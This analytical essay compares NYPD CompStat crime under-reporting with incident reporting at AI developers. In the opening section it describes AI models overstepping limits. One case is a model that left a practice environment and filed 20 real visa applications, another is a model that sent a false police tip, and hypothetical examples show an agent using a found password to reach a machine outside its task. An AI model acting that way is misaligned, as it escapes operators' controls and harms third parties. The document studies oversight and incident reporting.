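# CompStat and incident reporting at AI developers: does judging managers by incident counts suppress reports?

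## What is CompStat, and what counts as an incident at an AI developer?

CompStat is a management system in which police leaders regularly review recent crime data and question local commanders about it. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began it in 1994, and police forces across the United States and in several other countries have since copied it. Supporters credit it with much of New York's steep fall in crime. Critics argue that it also made crime figures less reliable. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, concluded from a survey of retired officers that pressure from management was a key reason for manipulated crime reports. AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI systems, also have mishaps to record. If they reviewed those mishaps the way the NYPD reviews crimes, their managers might also be tempted to manipulate reports.

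### Why New York created it

New York had 2,245 murders in 1990, the most in its history, and crime was a major issue in the 1993 mayoral election. The winner, Rudolph Giuliani, appointed William Bratton, a former head of the city's Transit Police, as police commissioner. Vincent Henry gives the reformers' account in *Compstat Management in the NYPD*. Bratton announced that he meant to cut crime significantly within a year, and replaced four of the department's five top chiefs in his first few weeks.

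Much of the trouble, according to Henry, was slow information. Crime statistics were often three to six months old by the time anyone had compiled them, too old to show where crime was currently happening. The top chiefs also rarely met with the commanders of the city's 76 precincts, the NYPD's local districts. Bratton's deputy Jack Maple had earlier been a transit police lieutenant, when he marked subway robberies on several hundred wall maps and sent officers to the places where the marks clustered. Bratton and Maple built CompStat on that practice (the name comes from a computer file called "Compare Stats"). They also gave precinct commanders the power to assign their officers as they saw fit, in uniform or plain clothes, and in exchange held them personally accountable for crime in their precincts.

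According to NYPD figures, major crimes fell 66% between 1993 and 2003, from 430,460 to 146,397, and murders fell from 1,927 to 598. How much of the decline CompStat caused is still disputed. Crime was also falling elsewhere, though more slowly. Between 1993 and 1999, murders fell 66% in New York and 37% in other American cities of more than 100,000 people.

### One review cycle

The cycle starts when someone tells an officer about a crime. The officer fills in a complaint report and names the offence under the New York State Penal Law, and a supervisor in the precinct reviews it. The headline figures cover only seven offences: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. These are called index crimes, after the crime index that the FBI compiles from similar categories. If the officer records a felony assault as a misdemeanor assault, the event drops out of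 the headline figures. Recording an event in a less serious category than the facts call for is called downgrading. The officers and supervisors who could downgrade a report work for the commander who will have to explain the total.

Henry's *Managing Crime and Quality of Life Using Compstat* describes the next steps. Each precinct enters a daily tally of the seven crimes and of the arrests for them. In the early years, the precinct copied the week's data onto a floppy disk and delivered it to a CompStat unit at headquarters. During the first year, precinct staff also counted the previous year's offences from paper files to provide a comparison for each new figure. The unit compiles the citywide database on Monday morning, with data up to midnight on Sunday. It delivers a printed report by Tuesday morning, and the first meeting of the week usually starts at seven on Wednesday morning.

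The report, about an inch thick, has a page for each precinct with its counts for the past week, the past month and the year to date, and the percentage change in each. Further pages rank all the precincts on each of the seven crimes, so every commander knows where their precinct stands and that everyone else in the room knows too. Henry stresses that the counts are preliminary. He defends this by arguing that the report is an early warning, and that a commander should respond to a 5% rise in robberies the same way whether the true figure is 4.8% or 5.2%. That is a good argument for using rough numbers to deploy officers, but a weaker one for using them to rank commanders.

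Maps accompany the tallies. Commanders brought large paper maps with clear plastic overlays and colored dots to the first meetings. From the summer of 1994, the CompStat unit used mapping software that could sort crimes by time of day and day of the week, which helped predict where the next ones would occur.

The department holds two meetings a week. Six or seven commanders from adjoining precincts attend each one in rotation, so each commander appears about once a month, although the figures and rankings come out every week. The commander stands at a podium facing a horseshoe of tables, with the top chiefs at the far end and a screen some thirty feet wide behind. The commander gives a briefing, and then the chiefs, who have read the report, ask questions. They tend to begin with whichever figures have gone up.

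Henry reproduces an exchange, recorded by the criminologist George Kelling in 1995, in which a crime count led to questions about what the police knew and what they were doing. Maple told a commander that the precinct had had eight rapes that month, four more than the year before, and asked what was going on. The commander broke the number down: four involved friends or family, one was a date rape, and three were by strangers, two of them apparently by the same person. Maple then questioned the detective in charge, and then another commander who had faced a similar problem a couple of months earlier. At the end of the presentation, everyone stood to applaud two patrol officers who had solved a string of robberies.

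The numbers can be very small. WNYC's *Crime By The Dots* describes Bratton's last meeting as commissioner, in 2016, where a deputy commissioner called for the commander of the 44th precinct, in the Bronx. The precinct had recorded 12 robberies the week before, one more than in the same week a year earlier. If it had not recorded one of those complaints as a robbery, the count would not have risen.

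### Removals and spread

CompStat has a reputation for ending careers. Henry reports that the new leadership replaced more than two thirds of the 76 precinct commanders (at least 51 people) within the first year. His total includes commanders whom the department promoted to more demanding jobs and those it moved to posts that suited "their less assertive management style", so it measures turnover rather than dismissals. It does not support a harsher version of the story, in which three quarters of commanders lost their posts within eighteen months for failing to bring the numbers down.

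It is also unclear how many of the commanders who lost their posts did so because of bad figures. Henry writes that commanders who "fail to achieve results" might lose their commands, which suggests that the figures mattered. He also writes that the meetings exposed managers who had risen through the ranks with little skill in managing crime, and that the department reassigned them, typically to lower-status positions, though many chose to retire instead. This suggests that what they knew and how they ran their precincts mattered too. A 1996 column in NYPD Confidential describes Maple and Louis Anemone, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, savaging commanders who could not answer questions about their crime strategy. The early evidence fits a system that punished ignorance at least as readily as a rising total, but a commander could not be sure before a meeting which of the two would matter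 that day. Fear of looking ignorant gives a commander a reason to study the precinct's crime, while fear of a rising total also gives a reason to want the total smaller.

None of this slowed CompStat's spread. In 1996 the Ford Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School gave it one of their awards for innovation in government, choosing it from about 1,500 applicants, and Bratton took it to Los Angeles when he became police chief there in 2002. In 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police agencies, surveyed 326 of its members. Of the 166 that replied, 79% used CompStat, as Eterno and colleagues report, and 52% said they had begun between 2006 and 2010. The 79% figure probably overstates CompStat's use among American police forces in general, because only half of the members answered and agencies that join a research association may be keener on new methods than most. New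 York still uses the system. In March 2025, Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch called it the greatest innovation in policing over the last century and said the department now looked at zones smaller than a precinct (citymeetings.nyc, *CompStat evolution and zone-based policing approach*, 2025).

### What counts as an incident

Police precincts count crimes, which the criminal law defines, but AI developers have no settled list of what to count. In the broadest sense, a safety incident is any event at a developer in which a model, or the people running it, breached a safety or security limit. In October 2026, NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published a narrower set of official definitions in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance concerns AI agents, which are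 systems that can act on their own in pursuit of a goal, such as by running programs or using websites. The agencies call the most advanced of these "super intelligence" (SI) agents, following the current administration's usage.

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. An event can qualify even if it harms no outsiders and never leaves the company's own machines.

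An SI control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The cybersecurity incident, an older category in federal law, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system, as well as violations of security policy. The agencies class an event as a control incident when an AI system is the source of the problem, and as a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

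Some hypothetical examples illustrate the differences. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up software on an isolated test machine.

- **Control incident:** The agent finds a password that an engineer left in a file, uses it to log in to a second machine outside its task, and runs its tests there.
- **Near miss:** The agent finds the password and writes a plan to use it, but the session reaches its time limit first.
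- **Ordinary cybersecurity incident:** A criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password and copies customer records. No AI agent takes any part.

Real events can be just as mundane. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During testing, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident under the new definition. That seems right, because nobody had hacked the model or told it to leave the practice environment.

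The definition leaves much to judgment, especially in the word "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA ask organizations to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scoring among areas that need future work. An AI developer's staff grade events on a scale their own company wrote, whereas a New York officer who downgrades a robbery departs from a published criminal code. The developer's staff therefore have more room to disagree about whether an event belongs in the count at all.

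### Where an incident can be lost

An incident has to pass through three steps before the public or a regulator can learn of it, and it can be lost at any of them.

A person or a monitoring program first has to notice the incident. The victim of a robbery usually knows about it and can call the police. When an AI agent acts outside its task, there may be no victim, and then the developer's own monitoring has to find the event.

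Escalation means telling people with the authority to act about an incident. An engineer who notices something odd writes an internal report and sends it to them. Escalation fails if the engineer keeps quiet, if a manager talks the engineer out of reporting, or if somebody files a serious event as a routine bug. All of these are forms of under-reporting, which means recording fewer or less serious events than occurred.

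Disclosure is the company's decision to tell someone outside about an incident. "Incident reporting" often means only this step. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses the phrase to mean a formal notification to a designated government body. A company could promptly notify the government of every incident its leaders knew about and still have a serious problem with internal reporting, because leaders know only about the incidents that reach them.

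Another case that Hoefer describes shows why the steps should be timed separately. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months. Going by these dates, most of the delay came before detection, and weak monitoring could by itself explain that part, even if no manager was reluctant to report the incident.

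Count-based accountability means rewarding or punishing managers according to the number of incidents recorded in their areas. This pressure would most directly affect escalation, since managers stand between the engineers who notice problems and the executives who review them. It could also affect detection, because a manager often decides how hard a team looks. We can ask about these incentives without knowing whether any AI developer reviews its managers this way. If a developer judged its managers every week on their incident counts, and the number of actual incidents stayed the same, would people inside the company report fewer of them?

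## Did CompStat lead New York's police to under-report crime?

New York police recorded less crime than victims reported to them in at least some precincts and years, as the department's own investigators confirmed. People still disagree about how common this was, how much CompStat contributed to it, and whether it casts doubt on the city's fall in crime.

### How a crime drops out of the count

The simplest way to under-report crime is not to write a report. In Truthout's *NYPD Leave Offenses Off the Books to Keep Crime Rates Down*, Jill Korber, a schoolteacher, describes going to a police station in Queens to report that a passing cyclist had groped her two days in a row. The first officer she met told her reporting it would be a waste of time because she did not know who the man was. Groping is not an index crime, so turning her away would not have improved the precinct's headline figures.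 Some officers discourage complaints because they are busy or dislike paperwork, and would do so without CompStat.

Officers can also take a report but undervalue the stolen goods. Theft of goods worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, which is an index crime, while theft of anything cheaper is petit larceny, which is not. Moskos (2010) gives the example of a stolen $2,000 laptop, whose theft may drop from a felony to a misdemeanor if an officer finds the same model on eBay for less than $1,000. A secondhand price is a defensible way to value a used laptop, so a reviewer might find nothing wrong with the report. According to *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013), a committee of former prosecutors that reported on the NYPD's audits in 2013 found cruder cases, in which someone had scratched out the value on a report to keep it under $1,000.

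A robbery is a theft by force, so an officer can record it as a separate theft and assault. One retired officer told Eterno and colleagues about a clear robbery that police recorded as two misdemeanors, larceny and assault. Someone had told the officer that this made no difference because the victim could not identify the robber anyway. Police can similarly record a burglary as criminal trespass by leaving the intruder's intent to commit a crime out of the report. Allinson (2012), in a review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, recounts how a detective questioning a rape suspect discovered six earlier attacks by the same man. Police had recorded most of them as trespasses, which the detective said required changing only one or two words in the narrative. As a result, the pattern would not have appeared on a map of rapes.

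Finally, police can record a theft as lost property, which is not a crime. Lost-property reports rose from 82,406 in 1997 to 118,385 in 2004, according to The Village Voice's *Something's Missing*. Recorded grand larcenies fell from 57,195 to 48,763 over the same years, according to police figures in Smith and Purtell's *Managing Crime Counts* (2006). If about a quarter of the extra lost-property reports were really grand larcenies, then grand larceny did not fall. The true share is unknown, and some of the rise may be real losses, because more people were carrying mobile phones and music players by 2004.

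### The Schoolcraft recordings

The most detailed evidence about a single precinct comes from Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in the 81st Precinct in Bedford-Stuyvesant, Brooklyn. For more than two years he secretly recorded every roll call, the briefing at the start of a shift. The Village Voice's *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed* describes recordings in which supervisors encouraged officers to disregard victims of serious crimes who wanted to file reports. In one, they told a whole shift not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come to the station house. The department's rules required a report even if the victim wouldn't talk to detectives, because the figures are supposed to cover every robbery that police hear about, including those they have little hope of solving.

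Schoolcraft also gave reporters the names of 14 crime victims from notes he had taken at the precinct. Five appeared to back up his allegations when the New York Daily News (2010) interviewed them, and the paper could not reach four others. In October 2010 the NYPD brought internal charges against the precinct's former commander, Steven Mauriello, along with two sergeants and two officers. Police Magazine (2010) reported that the charges against the four subordinates all concerned a single robbery complaint.

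The department's internal investigation covered much more than that one complaint, but it stayed secret until the Voice obtained a copy in 2012. Police had mishandled complaints from victims including a food delivery man whom robbers had beaten bloody and two people robbed at gunpoint. Longreads (2012) quotes the investigators as describing "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime in the 81st Precinct". This is strong evidence, because the recordings do not depend on anyone's memory and the investigators worked for a department that had every reason to prefer a different answer. But it covers only one precinct out of 76, and the NYPD called the case an isolated incident.

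### What retired officers reported

Eterno and colleagues surveyed retired officers to find out whether the problem was wider. In March 2012 they emailed 4,069 people of all ranks, using addresses from the NYPD's database of retirees, and 1,962 (48%) replied. They excluded 45 who had retired before 1981 and 147 who gave no usable retirement year, which left 1,770.

They asked whether each officer personally knew of crime reports that someone had changed to make the numbers look better than they were. They also asked how much pressure precinct staff had felt from management to do various things, on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

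| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of altered reports | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more instances | 15.4% | 13.4% | 28.5% |
| Pressure to lower index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Nearly a third of the officers who retired before CompStat existed knew of altered reports, so CompStat did not introduce the practice. The officers who retired between 1994 and 2001 worked under CompStat when it was new and the top chiefs were replacing dozens of commanders. The share of them who knew of altered reports was only four percentage points higher, a difference that chance could produce in groups of this size. They reported more pressure to lower index crime than the earlier retirees did, but also more pressure to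 be accurate.

The large increase came among those who retired from 2002 onwards, when Michael Bloomberg was mayor and Raymond Kelly was police commissioner. They reported even more pressure to lower index crime, while pressure for accuracy fell back to its earlier level. The department had held regular CompStat meetings since 1994, so the meetings alone do not explain the change. The way the department later ran CompStat is a better explanation. Eterno and colleagues suggest that once reported crime had fallen by more than 60%, further reductions became harder to achieve, and CompStat turned into a culture of "gaming numbers" to keep the figures falling.

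This interpretation has a problem, though, because the officers were describing periods of different lengths. The questionnaire limited those who retired in 1994 or later to events since 1994, while earlier retirees could draw on their whole careers. An officer who retired in 1996 therefore had two years to describe, and one who retired in 2010 had sixteen. Officers with more years to describe are more likely to have come across at least one altered report, even if such reports became no more common. The 34.5% figure may therefore understate how much changed in CompStat's first years, and the jump to 55.5% may overstate what changed later. The pressure scores do not build up with time served in the same way, so they are better evidence that management changed after 2001.

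Eterno and colleagues also found that, after allowing for the other answers, each extra point of reported pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36% higher odds that an officer knew of altered reports. Each extra point of reported pressure for accuracy was associated with 12% lower odds. Rank, race, sex and education made no significant difference. These results are consistent with pressure causing manipulation, but the same people answered both sets of questions. Anyone who had seen a supervisor downgrade a robbery would be likely to report pressure to downgrade, so the answers would be partly correlated even if pressure did not cause manipulation.

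The survey has other limits:

- The people in the database had volunteered to help the NYPD in emergencies, which Eterno and colleagues think would make them kinder to it than most retirees. However, half of those invited did not answer, and officers with a grievance may have been keener to reply.
- Some respondents were recalling events from decades earlier.
- "Personal knowledge" could include things that an officer had heard from someone else. Several officers may also have had the same scandal in mind, although Eterno and colleagues saw no sign of this in the written comments.
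- Nobody asked what share of reports police had altered. An officer might handle thousands in a career, so knowing of five altered ones is compatible with a trivial distortion or a serious one.

Some of these objections date from an earlier survey. In 2008, Eterno and Silverman surveyed retired captains and more senior officers. Of the 160 who had served under CompStat and knew of changes to crime reports, 78% considered at least some of the changes unethical, Allinson reports. City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that the captains might all have been thinking of the same few cases. Retired New York Times editors, it argued, would probably all say they knew of a reporter inventing quotes, because they would all remember Jayson Blair. It also objected that there was no figure for captains who had retired before CompStat. The 2012 survey supplied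 that comparison and asked how many instances each person knew of, but it did not establish how many separate cases the answers referred to.

### The audits and the 2013 committee

The NYPD's main defence is that it checks its own figures. It began routine audits in 1999, five years after CompStat started. Twice a year, its auditors take a sample of reports from every precinct, compare the drafts with the final versions and call back one complainant in five. They also check radio calls for crimes that nobody wrote up. Smith and Purtell, two public-policy academics, compared this system with those of eight other large police departments and judged it by far the most thorough. The share of reports with errors fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.8% in 2004. They concluded that the public could be reasonably confident that the figures were accurate.

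They acknowledged that their assessment was limited. They relied on written procedures and conversations with senior officers, and did not watch any audits or test whether the samples were sound. The New York City Police Foundation paid for the work.

One of their results can also support the opposite conclusion. From 1999 the auditors reviewed 233,537 reports, moving 4,608 to a more serious category and 972 to a less serious one. Smith and Purtell took this ratio of nearly five to one as evidence that the department leaned towards counting more crime. It does show that the auditors were willing to raise the count, but it also shows that precincts' mistakes usually made crimes look less serious. Strict auditing may explain some of this pattern. For example, the NYPD interprets the law so that a scratch from a thrown telephone counts as felony assault, which a reasonable officer might not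 expect. But the auditors corrected only the errors in their samples, so similar errors in other reports stayed in the figures.

Smith and Purtell also looked for signs that police were downgrading grand larcenies to petit larcenies. The grand larceny share of all larcenies stayed near 35% from 1997 to 2004, which they found reassuring. But a theft recorded as lost property appears in neither category, so this test could not detect it. The $1,000 threshold for grand larceny also had not changed since 1986, and rising prices should have pushed more thefts over it.

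The 2013 committee looked at the same audit system. Commissioner Kelly had appointed its members, three former federal prosecutors, in January 2011, under pressure from the Schoolcraft story and the survey of captains. One, Robert Morvillo, died during the review. The other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, published their findings in July 2013, about two years late. They praised the audits as robust and professional, but found that the audits were mostly designed to catch honest mistakes and that there were few other safeguards against deliberate manipulation of reports.

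The auditors' error rates for 2010 were low, at 1.6% overall and 2.1% for robbery, but the committee saw that such rates can mislead. When police downgrade a grand larceny, the report is filed under petit larceny or lost property, and the department did not allow for errors in those categories when it published its index crime totals. The committee applied the error rates for the lesser categories to all the reports in them and estimated that the 2009 total was missing 2,312 grand larcenies, or 4.6%, according to Perdido 03's *Report Finds NYPD Crime Statistics Are Easily Manipulated* (2013), a repost of the New York Times story. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives the committee's estimates of missing felony assaults as 619 in 2009, when police recorded just over 16,000, and 782 in 2010.

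The effect on trends was smaller. The NYPD had reported that grand larceny fell 3.6% between 2009 and 2010, and the committee's correction reduced the drop to 2.9%. For felony assault, it raised the increase from 1.1% to 2%. These corrections don't distinguish mistakes from manipulation, and they depend on what the auditors caught.

The committee did not estimate how often officers deliberately manipulated reports. It reviewed the auditing system but did not examine the written complaints itself, and it had no power to compel evidence. But it noted that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors there reviewed every report. It wrote that, at worst, this could mean the supervisors were complicit.

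Every officer and commander the committee interviewed denied feeling pressure to manipulate reports. They came from only four precincts, which Eterno told Morganteen (2013) the police department had handpicked. They also had an obvious reason to deny it, because their own commissioner had appointed the committee. One officer nevertheless admitted that he might inflate the figures at the end of a year so that his superiors would not expect too much of him afterwards, according to *Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property*.

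### Figures that change after release

The NYPD's first published crime figures still tend to be too low. The department announces each month's total within days of the month's end, then keeps correcting it. In *Reality Check*, written for the civic journal Vital City, retired NYPD deputy inspector John Hall (2026) compared the first and later versions of 95 monthly totals from 2018 to November 2025. Every total went up, by an average of 2.7%. Weiss and Chiwaya (2015) had already reported discrepancies in the monthly figures in *NYPD Crime Statistics Off by up to 229 Incidents a Month*.

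These revisions distort the announced trends because the NYPD compares a new month's largely uncorrected figures with the corrected figures for the same month a year earlier. For the second quarter of 2025, it announced a 3.4% fall in major crime. Lane (2026) reported in *Crime is mostly down in NYC* that the fall shrank to 0.5% after the department added more than 900 crimes. The department also celebrated a fall in subway crime in the first half of 2025, which later became a rise of about 1.5%. It replied that such revisions are standard and that, excluding the pandemic, 2025 was still the safest year on the subways since 2009.

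Most of these revisions have innocent explanations. Murder counts rise the most, by 13.5%, mainly because some victims die weeks after an attack that police first recorded as an assault. Felony assaults rise by 4.4%, often because medical records show a broken bone. Car thefts fall by about 1% because some of the cars turn out to have been towed.

Hall does think that incentives play some part, since precinct commanders look better when crimes start out in a lower category. Later correction would not remove that incentive, because a commander has to explain the latest count at the next CompStat meeting, long before auditors have finished checking it. If the auditors later move some crimes back to a higher category, that raises the baseline for the following year and makes the next comparison look better too.

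Subway crime is the hardest case to interpret. Counts were revised upward by an average of 2.2% a year between 2018 and 2022, but by 11.2% in 2025. In March 2025 the department removed Captain Steven Hyland from command of a transit district in Queens. Its investigators alleged that he had told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify legitimate complaints. The department said only a handful of reports were involved. Hall writes that the larger revisions could be due to wider downgrading, stricter auditing or officers new to transit work, and that the cause cannot be determined from the figures.

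### Was there manipulation, and was the fall in crime real?

Police did manipulate crime reports, and the practice outlasted several commissioners. Even the Manhattan Institute, in its defence of CompStat, counted 11 confirmed cases of intentional misreporting since 2002, and four commanders lost their posts as a result. In 2015, under Bratton, the department charged 19 officers in the 40th Precinct, in the Bronx, after finding 55 mishandled complaints from a four-month period (Small, Fractenberg and Weiss, 2015, *19 Officers in NYPD's 40th Pct Face Charges for Underreporting Crime Stats*). Confirmed cases are only a minimum, and the full extent is unknown because no outside body has traced a random sample of victims' complaints into the figures.

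CompStat pressure probably made manipulation more common, though this has not been proven. Retired officers described commanders who lived in fear of humiliation at the podium, and their pressure scores also support this conclusion. City Journal's defence conceded that some people will try to game any system that holds managers responsible for measured results, but argued that the remedy is to catch them and that the NYPD did.

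CompStat's defenders have the better case on the separate question of whether crime really fell. Murder is the hardest crime for police to hide, and recorded murders fell slightly more steeply than major crimes as a whole in CompStat's first decade. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures for homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft with health records, insurance claims and surveys of crime victims, and found that they matched closely. Eterno and Silverman replied that the medical examiner's office was not independent of the police. They also argued, as Allinson recounts, that the NYPD's tough questioning of people who reported stolen cars had put many off claiming on their insurance. That might explain some missing claims, but most people whose insured car has been stolen will put up with tough questioning to get their money.

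Victim surveys are useful because they include people the police turned away. Two federal researchers, Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose, found that survey results and police figures for New York moved together more closely after 1994 than before. They published this in 2003, so we can't learn much from it about the Bloomberg years, when the retired officers reported the most manipulation. The two measures could also have fallen together even if the police figures overstated the drop.

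Hospital records, however, suggest that the police under-reported assaults. Emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the NYPD reported that assaults had dropped by nearly half. Visits for gun assaults rose from 224 to 514. But New York had roughly 650 murders in 1999, many of them shootings, and more people survive being shot than die of it. The count of 224 must have missed most of the victims, so part of the increase may come from better record-keeping. Hospital admissions for assault injuries, which should depend less on emergency-room record-keeping, rose by 15%. Even that increase is hard to reconcile with a large fall in assaults.

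Trends in lesser crimes raise a similar doubt. Between 2000 and 2009, felony assaults fell 42% and misdemeanor assaults only 9%. Burglaries fell 41% while criminal trespasses rose 71%. Downgrading would produce this pattern, but so would changes in policing. Officers record more trespasses when they make more trespass arrests, and mandatory-arrest laws for domestic violence probably increased the number of recorded minor assaults.

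Manipulation on the scale that anyone has documented could turn a small annual rise in crime into a small annual fall, but it could not have produced New York's long decline. City Journal put the total fall in crime since CompStat began at 77%. By a rough calculation, the true fall was about 76% if the police were missing 5% of index crimes by the end of that period, which is about what the committee estimated for grand larceny. Even if they were hiding a third of all index crimes by the end and none at the start, crime fell by about two thirds. The size of the fall in felony assault is the most doubtful.

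## Did the same happen in other police forces?

Comparing many police departments before and after they adopted CompStat is a better test than New York's figures, in which the effects of the system cannot be separated from those of the people who ran it. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse made this comparison in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (2020), using 23 years of data from 47 departments in large American cities. She found signs that CompStat made manipulation of crime figures more common. Investigations in Washington, D.C., have since found downgrading too, though a Chicago audit found few errors. In England and Wales, police failed to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them, and targets were only one of the reasons.

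### Forty-seven departments, before and after

Eckhouse searched newspapers, police websites and other public sources to find out when each department adopted CompStat or a similar system. The median year of adoption was 2003. She matched those dates with the crime and arrest figures that departments send to the FBI.

She compared each city with its own past, so that lasting differences between cities could not produce the result, and she allowed for changes that affected every city in the same year. Suppose that some outcome rose by three points in a city after it adopted CompStat, and by one point over the same years in cities that changed nothing. The method would attribute the other two points to CompStat. As an equation:

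$$Y_{it} = \beta\,\mathrm{CompStat}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \mathrm{City}_i + \mathrm{Year}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Y is the outcome in city i in year t. CompStat is 0 before a city adopts the system and 1 afterwards, and X stands for other things that change over time, such as population. The City terms account for lasting differences between cities, the Year terms account for changes shared by all cities, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β, the main number of interest, is the average change in Y that goes with adopting CompStat.

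Finding an outcome that would reveal manipulation was harder. If an officer records a robbery as a larceny, the FBI receives only the larceny. Eckhouse found an exception in reports that police mark "unfounded", meaning they decided the crime never happened. This removes the report from the crime count, but the FBI's data still show how many reports were marked this way.

Police can mark reports of any crime as unfounded. Eckhouse argues that rape is the only crime for which they have a ready excuse to do this improperly, because many people wrongly believe that false rape reports are especially common. Police in Baltimore used the word as a verb and spoke openly of having "unfound" a rape complaint. Her method allows for some rape reports being false. It assumes only that the share of reports that are actually false did not happen to jump when cities adopted CompStat.

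After adoption, the share of rape reports that police marked unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points. The average share was 6.8%, so this was an increase of more than a quarter.

CompStat might have raised the unfounded share without any manipulation, by improving record-keeping so that police formally closed false reports they would once have left open. Eckhouse checked for this with placebo tests, running the same analysis on murder and car theft. Better record-keeping should raise the unfounded share for these crimes too, but manipulation should not, because murders are hard to hide and police lack a similar excuse for dismissing car thefts. Some owners do falsely report thefts to claim insurance, however.

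| Crime | Change in unfounded share after adoption (percentage points) | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | +1.6 to +2.0 | ±1.0 |
| Car theft | +0.3 to +0.5 | ±0.6 |
| Murder | −0.7 to −0.6 | ±1.0 |

The ranges come from running the analysis with and without adjusting for each city's population and racial makeup. She left out eight cities because they supplied no figures on unfounded reports.

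Only the change for rape is clearly different from zero, which counts against better record-keeping as the explanation. The test is not decisive, because the margin of error for car theft is wide enough to include a rise of about one point, half the size of the rise for rape. Also, a change that affected only rape cases would not show up in either placebo. For example, a department might reorganize its sex-crimes detectives in the same year it adopts CompStat, and the new team might close a backlog of old complaints.

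### What else could explain the result?

Cities chose when to adopt CompStat, and some may have done so when other things were changing, such as the party in power or the public's tolerance of crime. Eckhouse found no systematic trend in crime in the years before adoption, and her results held up when she accounted for mayors' parties. Most local news articles described CompStat as routine modernization. When Austin adopted it, the head of the police association said he was waiting to see whether it worked. Eckhouse acknowledges that she cannot rule out some unmeasured change that coincided with adoption.

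Another weakness of her method is that it compares cities adopting CompStat partly with cities that already have it. If manipulation grows over the years, as the survey of retired New York officers suggests it may have done there, the early adopters' figures are still rising when they serve as the comparison, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

The study also treats every version of CompStat alike, whether a department's chief used the meetings to solve problems or to humiliate people. The result is an average over both, so it cannot show whether harsh questioning does more damage than regular review.

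Arrests are easier to interpret. After adoption, arrests for minor offences such as drug possession, vandalism and disorderly conduct rose by at least 3,500 a year in the average city, or about 12% of the typical total. That figure excludes New York, whose police force is so large that including it raises the average to more than 20,000. CompStat departments often treat arrests as evidence of effort, and the central idea of a formal model in the same paper is that officers can count on being able to make minor arrests. The increase suggests that officers changed their behavior in response to what their superiors measured, although it is not under-reporting.

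Departments also reported solving a larger share of serious crimes. Part of this improvement may not be real, because a report counts as cleared if police mark it unfounded. The extra unfounded reports account for more than half of the improvement for rape.

Recorded serious crime did not fall after departments adopted CompStat. This does not fit supporters' claim that CompStat reduces crime, but critics also need to explain it. If departments had started hiding large numbers of serious crimes, the recorded total should have fallen even if the true number stayed the same. Most likely, the hiding was too small to see in the totals. Eckhouse's estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error is more than 6,000 incidents per city per year, so a city could have hidden a few thousand without a visible effect.

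Her evidence of manipulation therefore comes from one crime and one way of removing it from the count. She regards this as a lower bound, probably far below the true amount, because downgrading crimes and refusing to take reports can't be detected in national data. She cites newspaper investigations that found these practices by reviewing individual cases. In one, the Los Angeles Times identified nearly 1,200 violent crimes that Los Angeles police had misclassified as minor incidents.

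### Washington, D.C.: two readings of the same interviews

Washington, D.C. is the most thoroughly investigated recent case and the most political. In July 2025 a local television station, NBC4, reported that the city's Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) had suspended a district commander accused of changing crime statistics. In August, President Trump took temporary control of the department, alleging that it had faked its figures to make the city look safe. Republicans in Congress wanted to prove that allegation, and Democrats wanted to disprove it.

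The Republican majority's staff on the House Oversight Committee reported first, publishing *Leadership Breakdown* in December 2025. It relies on interviews with eight commanders: the seven then running the city's police districts and one the department had suspended. They described how crime briefings had changed under Pamela Smith, who became chief in 2023. Earlier chiefs had held one a week since the 1990s, but Smith held five, two in person and three by video. Commanders said that she berated people in front of their colleagues when crime rose. One, whose district had had about 13 robberies within a day, recalled leaving a briefing wanting to say "I swear I did not commit them". Another commander testified that Smith had threatened to replace this colleague with someone who could control crime.

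The pressure centered on the nine kinds of felony that MPD includes in its public daily crime report. The city council had recently created several intermediate offences, which the daily report leaves out. For example, the report includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not endangerment with a firearm, which covers reckless shooting that hits nobody.

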